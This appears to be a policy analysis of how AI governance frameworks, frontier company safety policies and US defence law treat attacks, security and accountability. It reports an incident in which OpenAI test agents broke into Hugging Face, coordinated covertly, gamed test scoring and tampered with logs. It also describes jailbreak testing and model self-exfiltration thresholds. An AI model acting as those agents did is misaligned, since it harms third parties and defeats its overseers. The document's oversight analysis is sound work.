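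The audit adapted its method from a 2020 study that found 148 issues in three American digital security standards, slightly more than the 136 the audit found in the AI documents. The documents differ in length and subject, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that careful readers can find well over a hundred issues in almost any set of standards. A large total is therefore poor evidence that AI frameworks in particular neglect security.

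Some of the individual observations in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* are still useful. ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" protection without defining it, and the researchers found that NIST's guidance on tracking and on third-party suppliers lacked methods and intervals. The paper also acknowledges that the British toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security manuals, and it reasonably warns organisations that use them that way. But it can't support a ranking of the three documents or any percentage for how much of the threat they miss.

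### Counts of articles about frameworks

The claim that AI governance frameworks around the world neglect security, reported in May 2026, comes from *AI Governance Risk Tiering for Sustainable Digital Infrastructure* (2026), a literature review from Qassim University in Saudi Arabia. The 95 "frameworks" it refers to are academic articles published between January 2020 and June 2025, 37 of them in a single journal, *Government Information Quarterly*. The results describe what researchers wrote about AI governance, which may be quite different from what laws and standards require.

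The review reports that 71 of the 95 articles gave explicit guidance on privacy and 55 covered ethics at a high level, while security, accountability and bias received much less practical treatment. Its figures aren't entirely consistent, since the counts in one breakdown (42 articles covering both privacy and ethics, 30 only privacy, 14 only ethics and 10 neither) add up to 96, not 95.

The full comparison has nine columns: privacy, performance, precision, ethics, customisation, integration, resilience, automation and cost. It has no column for security or accountability. "Resilience" may partly overlap with security, but readers can't use this comparison to check the claim that security is missing.

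The review ranks accountability and transparency, together with ethics, as the most frequent subjects in the articles, yet concludes that accountability mechanisms are largely absent. Both could be true, since an article can discuss accountability at length without describing a mechanism such as an audit trail. If so, this is evidence against the idea that governance has given up security for accountability, because the review finds both lacking in practical detail.

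*Bridging AI Governance and Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Wei, Chang and Sha, 2026) also surveys the literature rather than governance documents. It used software to group publications by topic, and attacks and vulnerabilities formed one theme while governance and social issues formed another. This fits the impression that two communities are writing separately, but software that sorts texts by vocabulary will tend to separate lawyers' writing from engineers' even where they agree.

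Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 references in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* and divided all of AI governance into three kinds of "security". They put accountability and legal duties under "ethical security", and privacy and bias under "derivative security". They explain that they don't mean to equate ethics with cybersecurity. But a search of their survey for "security" would also count the accountability material, so someone who has read the text needs to check keyword counts.

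### Attack in 684 American federal documents

The most informative recent count is in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026). They examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks, they recorded whether a document mentioned the risk and whether it also described clear measures against it, which usually took at least a paragraph.

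| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Detailed share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |

Almost half of the documents mention attacks and vulnerabilities, more than any other of the 24 risks. This is strong evidence that American federal policy does not overlook them. But most mentions are brief. Hung and colleagues describe documents that call for a plan to manage security vulnerabilities without setting criteria for judging it, or for coordination between departments without giving anyone a task.

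The 22% figure is low partly because so many documents mention security in passing. Security ranks second among the 24 risks by number of documents with detailed measures, behind governance failure and tied with "lack of capability or robustness", the category for systems that perform unreliably under varying conditions. On this evidence, federal documents cover accidents and attacks about equally, and most cover neither in much detail.

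The study's figures don't allow a direct comparison between attacks and accountability, because accountability isn't one of the 24 risks. A document that assigns responsibilities and requires audits counts under the related heading "governance failure" only if it also discusses how such arrangements might fail, so the figures leave out many ordinary accountability provisions. The security category includes flaws in hardware and software tools as well as attempts to fool a model.

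A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents after being compared with human reviewers on just six documents. An error rate of a few percentage points could easily reverse the order of the counts of 73, 72 and 71, but would be much less likely to eliminate the gap between 332 mentions of security and 38 of AI systems that pursue their own goals.

### Words, duties and legal force

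A count of mentions can show which subjects policymakers think they should raise. It can also show whether attention is growing, if researchers apply the same coding to documents from different years. It can't show how much protection the words provide, because the British defence ministry's single sentence on secure systems would count for as much as the whole draft European cybersecurity standard.

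Results also depend on what counts as one document. Counting the NIST framework together with NIST's separate security guidance would give a very different result from counting it alone. In the federal study, some sections of bills count as whole documents, so a long statute can carry more weight than a short one of equal importance.

These counts usually leave out general laws as well. Hung and colleagues found that only 20% of the federal documents on AI-enabled fraud and manipulation mentioned finance, a sector experts consider extremely vulnerable to both. But banks already have supervisors and fraud rules that don't mention AI, and the AGORA archive, which the study used, typically excludes such rules. So Hung and colleagues present the gap as a reason to investigate further and do not conclude that banks lack protection.

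A better test of the emphasis on accountability would be to count individual duties and record whether each one concerned accidents, attacks or responsibility, whether it was binding, and whether it required a result. Researchers would also need to follow references to other documents and publish their coding so that others could find mistakes like the swapped rows in the 2025 audit. None of these studies did all of that, so the evidence for a general imbalance still comes mainly from close reading of particular texts.

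## Safety policies of frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies' safety policies largely reverse the pattern in other governance frameworks, emphasizing resistance to deliberate misuse over accountability. A frontier safety policy is a company's published commitments on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It usually starts with an adversary, such as someone who wants help with a biological weapon, and describes safeguards to stop that person from misusing the model or stealing it. It contains much less on how outsiders could check or enforce the commitments.

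METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve. The three oldest, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

### How a capability triggers a safeguard

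A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might have. The company tests its models for that ability, and a model that has it needs stronger safeguards. A model too weak to help with a weapon needs little protection against people who would ask for that help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December:

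- *Known chemical and biological weapons.* The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- *New chemical and biological weapons.* The model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- *Sabotage by AI.* Organisations rely heavily on the system, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
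- *Automated research.* Models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

At the lowest of these thresholds, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. They include access controls, measures against theft, and classifiers that screen for dangerous content.

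Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, adds an "alert threshold" somewhat below each critical level to give Google's engineers time to prepare. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body must accept before general release. The critical levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI research.

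OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High in any of these categories needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm before customers have access.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on the model without waiting for proof, which is how a precautionary threshold ought to work.

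### Which thieves the security measures are meant to stop

Google and Anthropic both refer to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, which defined each level by the attackers it should stop. Level 2 should stop opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, and level 3 should stop organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state-backed hackers, and level 5 their highest-priority operations.

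For models that reach its critical levels on weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. Google acknowledges that states might want a model that is very good at cyber attacks, but considers stronger security "likely not warranted", because automated defence could limit the damage and the extra security would slow innovation. That judgement is open to challenge, but Google does disclose which attacker it leaves out and why. Google recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it.

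These levels are recommendations, even for Google. It may accept weaker security if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) designed the ASL-3 security standard to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. For more capable models, the current policy recommends that the whole industry protect against top-tier states and malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan at that stage, however, is to fund ambitious security research and monitor all its important development work.

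OpenAI's framework lists types of security controls but does not rank the attackers they should stop. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI expects to stop a foreign intelligence service or only a criminal gang.

Some of these measures would also help ordinary organisations. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans that required more than one person to authorise access to model weights (Anthropic, 2026). The invented bank needed a similar check on its dishonest analyst.

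### How the companies test their safeguards against misuse

Anthropic recommends that developers show that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". This comes close to requiring a result, though it sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

Much of Anthropic's testing relies on bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This comparison is a more demanding test than a fixed list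 of old attacks, but its weakness is that Anthropic judged the results itself.

Google combines automated tests, red-teaming and research on threats. It also considers how often people have tried each kind of misuse, and may accept weaker safeguards if attempts are rare. That would be sensible for accidents, but few recorded attempts may mean that nobody is interested, the capability is new, or monitoring missed others.

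OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's clearer structure but found that it seldom states how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

In the FAR.AI tests, the Anthropic and OpenAI models withstood the attacks and Google's did not, which suggests that companies with similar policies can provide very different levels of protection. Google may still have followed its policy, which requires these safeguards only when a model reaches one of the policy's capability levels. A customer could not have predicted the difference by reading the three documents.

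### Models that might act against their developer

All three companies consider the possibility that a model will work against them, which most of the laws and standards leave out.

A model reaches Google's threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" when it can learn enough about its surroundings and evade enough basic oversight that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from models that only its own staff use, and adds monitoring if necessary. The company's security against theft is also meant to stop a model from copying itself out of its systems.

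Anthropic recommends dividing access within the company, reviewing code, monitoring models, and gathering evidence on whether they are able or inclined to commit sabotage. It also warns that AI systems may eventually produce much of the analysis used to judge their own safety. Analysts would then have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence.

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The 2025 critique described the proposed safeguards as a great improvement on the single sentence in the previous version, but still inadequate, and noted that only the cyber category triggers them.

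| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber attacks; manipulation of people; AI research; stealth |
| Thieves covered | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees | Not ranked | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups; stronger attackers for AI research models |
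| Thieves excluded | Targeted state programmes and sophisticated insiders, under ASL-3 | None named | States, at Security Level 2+ |
| Tests of misuse safeguards | Red-teaming, bug bounties, automated search for jailbreaks | Evidence reviewed by an internal advisory group | Red-teaming, automated tests, safety case |
| Model acting against its developer | Monitoring, divided access, published risk reports | Safeguards for large-scale internal use, triggered by cyber capability | Periodic risk assessments, with monitoring if needed |
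| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance body |
| Outside check | Review of risk reports, compulsory in some cases | Third-party tests where the company sees a need | Outside experts "as needed" |

### What the policies leave out

The policies address only very severe harm. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policies therefore contain nothing relevant to a bank whose model misreads cheques or an employer whose recruitment tool is biased.

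Most manipulation by outsiders also falls below this threshold. If the employer's tool runs on one of these models, the policies don't promise protection against hidden instructions in a CV. Google's additional security measures include checking training data for tampering and processing untrusted inputs in isolation, but their purpose is to protect the model's weights. The companies work on prompt injection outside these policies, and Anthropic says its policy isn't meant to be comprehensive. Still, a business that modeled its AI governance on one of these policies would lack protection against the attacks it is most likely to face.

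The policies are also weak on outside accountability, though internal accountability is stronger, at least at Anthropic. Staff can report breaches anonymously and are protected from retaliation. At least 200 employees receive the full version of each risk report, a regular publication that explains the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards against them. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not hold company stock directly, can demand an outside review.

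Without such a demand, outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its published version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. A third party also checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked.

The governance and accountability section of Google's Frontier Safety Framework is one paragraph, which says that responsibilities are clearly allocated but not to whom. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement, though it otherwise considers the new version an improvement.

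### Commitments that companies loosened

Anthropic relaxed some of its early commitments after a year's experience. In 2024, after completing one round of full evaluations three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had forced teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

In May 2025, Anthropic widened the group of attackers excluded from its security standard from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that few employees would be capable of the theft. The first argument is reasonable as a way of setting priorities. The second is weaker, because a single employee would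 be enough.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separated what the company would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Most of the stronger protections for future models went into the recommendations. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. In the policy, it explains that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

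GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy had committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI was concerned that other companies might now weaken their own policies, and that the new version relies heavily on Anthropic's own reporting. Anthropic's argument is stronger for pauses than for security, because a company that pauses alone may lose its influence, whereas protecting its weights well mostly means spending money and accepting inconvenience.

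The rewrite also brought Anthropic's policy closer to the accountability frameworks described earlier. Anthropic still promises to maintain its current protections, but many of its firm commitments about future models are now about reports, reviewers and approvals.

Anthropic can do more than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the company loosened its policy to avoid ever stopping, although the pause is voluntary and the company can end it whenever it chooses.

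OpenAI's main changes came in April 2025, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described them as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that mass manipulation was no longer among the company's critical risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Google has kept what it calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

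OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). To do so under its framework, OpenAI must announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

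Google and Anthropic also consider competitors' behaviour when making decisions. The argument for this, and for the similar exemption in the EU's Code of Practice, is sound because attackers gain little from another unprotected model if an equally capable one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, they will all protect their models only as well as the least protected one. The argument also depends on the two models being equally dangerous, which is hard to establish from outside.

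### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act add

GovAI notes that company policies became a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53 as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models when they release them. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

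SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A company must describe its security, but the law sets no minimum level and doesn't specify which kinds of attackers the security must stop. The company must also comply with the framework it publishes, which makes its promises enforceable. This improves on a purely voluntary policy, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal commitments in separate documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It states that the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic similarly has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Regulators may therefore find the broader promises harder to enforce.

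New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties were due to start in January 2027. Like SB 53, which it follows closely, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also creates a state office to oversee these developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. Fast reporting helps against attackers who may return, but the Act, like SB 53, leaves the level of security largely to the developer.

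Anthropic's chief executive has since called for stronger legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Such a law would provide the outside enforcement that Anthropic's own policy lacks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During tests of their cyber abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without being told to. The incident tested the policies' provisions on models acting against their developers.

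METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs, which investigators need to establish what happened.

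The safeguards in OpenAI's framework depended on the company correctly estimating what its models could do. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model. The timing of the safeguards was another weakness. Most of OpenAI's requirements for a High rating apply before release, but these models were still in testing. A company has to run dangerous tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it needs strong containment before it knows the answer.

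OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework. It paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by models, with six initial reports. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to release, starting with containing models during research.

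These measures address the technical failure better than the lack of outside oversight. METR's staff had useful access and reported that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they were there by agreement with OpenAI, and for only six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR had documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

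California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under the law, a loss of control is generally reportable only if it causes death or injury. The law makes an exception for models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has a similar weakness.

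California used more general law when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming that it had misled and endangered the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

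OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the Hugging Face attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point may be fair, given METR's findings about other companies, but it does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

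The case avoids the problem of causation that Qi and colleagues described, because no customer came between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The state has to prove its allegations, and the fines could be small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The other remedies matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, which none of the three policies lets an outsider do.

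## Attack enters US defence law, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon's 2020 principles did not mention attackers. The older directive did, but it covered only weapons. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Department of Defense to write a security policy for all its AI. Six months later, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to make sure that neither an enemy nor a supplier could disable the systems that troops depend on. American defence policy now covers deliberate interference much more fully than it did in 2020, but some of the new rules are aimed at AI companies that restrict how the military uses their models.

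### Section 1512: a policy against named attacks

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and "associated governance" of AI. The policy must address jailbreaks, prompt injection, model tampering, data leakage and supply chain attacks. It must also address model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, usually by studying its answers to many queries, and model serialisation attacks, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a trained model.

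The policy has to cover all the department's AI, including software that the weapons directive left out, such as a program that identifies vehicles in drone footage.

The list of attacks suits that software less well because it omits evasion and data poisoning. Evasion includes the painted decoy, which is probably the easiest attack for an enemy in the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mentions poisoning in its summary of Section 1512, but Congress put it in Section 1513. Officials could still cover both attacks, because the word "including" comes before the list and another clause requires standards that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". If rushed, though, they might treat the seven named threats as a complete list.

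Section 1512 combines resistance to attack with accountability. The department must set standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring. It must also apply security measures throughout a system's life and train staff to recognise weaknesses specific to AI. These requirements are all processes, and Congress set no minimum level of resistance that a model must reach.

The department must also review its own AI security and report to Congress on any gaps, the risk from AI software that staff use without authorisation, and any extra powers or resources it needs.

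### Section 1513: security rules for contractors

Congress extended security duties to suppliers in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The Department of Defense must write a security framework for the AI it buys, then change its purchasing rules to make contractors follow it. The rules will apply to any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system, and will cover model weights, source code and training data as well as the finished product. In *CMMC for AI*, an analysis from the law firm Crowell & Moring, Ferraro calls the provision "an important first".

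The framework must address tampering, theft, poisoned data, counterfeit parts and risks from the department's own workforce. Anyone who followed it would have to consider people like the dishonest analyst at the invented bank, whom an organisation using NIST's framework could easily overlook.

Congress also specified in general terms how capable an attacker the framework should assume. The department must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest skilled attackers most. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence and military command. Foreign intelligence services are obvious attackers of such systems, yet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and Google's Security Level 2+ both exclude state attackers to some extent. A company that sells to the Pentagon may eventually have to protect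 its model weights better than its own safety policy requires.

The law's weak point is timing, because Congress set a deadline for a progress update but none for completing the framework or changing the purchasing rules. It also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favour speed, and suggest that Congress may have to keep pressing for risks such as tampering to be taken seriously.

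### Which deadlines the department met

Three deadlines under these sections have passed. The Section 1512 policy and the Section 1513 update were due on 16 June 2026, and the report on the department's existing AI security was due on 31 August. There is no official public confirmation of whether the department met them.

Two opinion articles in the Washington Examiner discuss the deadlines. *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that the June deadline for the update had passed, but doesn't say that the department missed it. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* appeared three weeks before the August deadline, so it could not say whether the report arrived.

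The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the department failed to produce the update and the report, because both go to congressional committees and the law doesn't require the department to publish them. It is somewhat stronger evidence that the department failed to produce the policy, which would have to reach staff across the department to have any effect.

The second article also reports a possible obstacle to Section 1513. Congress told the department to build the new framework, where feasible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security. According to the article, the department suspended the second phase of that scheme on 13 July, four months before it was due to start, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies. If so, the department is reconsidering the scheme while Congress wants it to cover AI.

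### The January strategy and "responsible AI"

The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. On 9 January 2026, about three weeks after the NDAA became law, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy with very different priorities. The Department of War (2026) tells leaders that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The department wants to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where leaders must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

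Thirty days is a short time to look for attacks on an unfamiliar model. But AISI found that newer models can be much harder to jailbreak, so keeping old models in service is also a security risk. Quick replacement makes sense if testing is just as quick, but the strategy sets a time limit for deployment without requiring a minimum level of testing against attack.

The board cannot cancel Sections 1512 and 1513, but it might be able to waive individual rules that the department writes under them, unless those rules repeat something in the statute. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the officials who run military purchasing programmes, Courtney contrasts the strategy's order to move at wartime speed with the NDAA's binding security requirements, both of which those officials will have to satisfy.

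In a passage on "responsible AI", the strategy promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Its two main demands are that models contain no ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and that they come without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The department had until 8 July to add "any lawful use" terms to every contract for AI services.

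Hegseth gave a slightly wider definition elsewhere. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes him as saying that responsible AI includes truthful AI "employed securely". Kraus sees security as one subject on which the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree. The written passage on responsible AI doesn't mention security. The strategy describes enemies mainly as competitors whom the United States must outpace, and its public text doesn't discuss enemies tampering with American models. A classified annex covers further projects.

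### What became of the 2020 principles

The strategy does not mention or repeal the ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent", but noted that the strategy did not explicitly withdraw the department's preference for human control. But the strategy orders the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, which could eventually mean rewriting the principles.

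For now, the Department of War's ethical principles for AI survive mainly through references in other documents. According to the department's announcement of its 2023 weapons directive, the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. Section 1533 of the NDAA orders a framework for assessing the department's AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean the department's own principles.

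That framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool with 50 users could therefore be exempt from the compulsory assessment, even if an enemy had strong reasons to deceive it.

The neglect of the principles has probably done more harm to accountability than to resistance to attack, since they never mentioned attackers.

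### How Anthropic became a supply chain risk

Congress had already treated some AI suppliers as threats. Section 1532 of the NDAA bars the Defense Department from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran more generally, unless the secretary grants a waiver. The obvious concern is that a hostile government could influence the supplier. In early 2026, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", though it is an American company, after it sought to limit how the military used its Claude models.

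*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes contract negotiations in February in which Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He then declared the company a supply chain risk, which Klare says essentially barred it from federal contracts, although many federal agencies continued to use Claude.

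Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* instead reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against these two uses. If so, the department was the side asking for new terms, which would fit the strategy's order on "any lawful use".

The dispute led to two court rulings on designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The vote was two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next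 Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because a supplier can pose a real security risk and the government can still act against it for an improper reason.

The government's argument has some force, because a company that can change or withdraw a model already has the access a foreign hacker would have to steal, and a commander cannot easily replace a model in the middle of an operation. But the argument applies to almost any supplier that can update or switch off its models remotely, whether or not it objects to particular uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* from June reports agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on the department's classified networks. Unless the government controls updates on those networks, it faces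 much the same risk from these companies.

In its favour, Anthropic stated its limits openly during negotiations, whereas a saboteur would have hidden them. The department could have refused the terms and bought another model without calling the company a security risk.

The government's argument also covers two different problems. A supplier may alter a system after delivery, which the department can prevent by running the model on its own computers and approving each update. A model may refuse some tasks because its developer trained it to, and the department can discover much of this by testing the model before buying it. Frontier companies restrict how their models are used because customers may misuse them, but a military customer may see the same restrictions as interference with its operations.

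### Four pillars in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and set out four pillars:

- *Adoption.* Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.
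- *Adaptation.* They should adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers.
- *Assurance.* AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test them, and no company or adversary may be able to disable them.
- *Accountability.* Agencies must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for meeting these obligations.

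The assurance pillar contains all the protection against attack. The accountability pillar is about civil liberties, so it is narrower than the 2020 principle on responsibility. If an enemy tricked a commander's system into striking the wrong building, the commander could still face military justice, but the accountability pillar does not make commanders answerable for checking beforehand how easily the system could be fooled.

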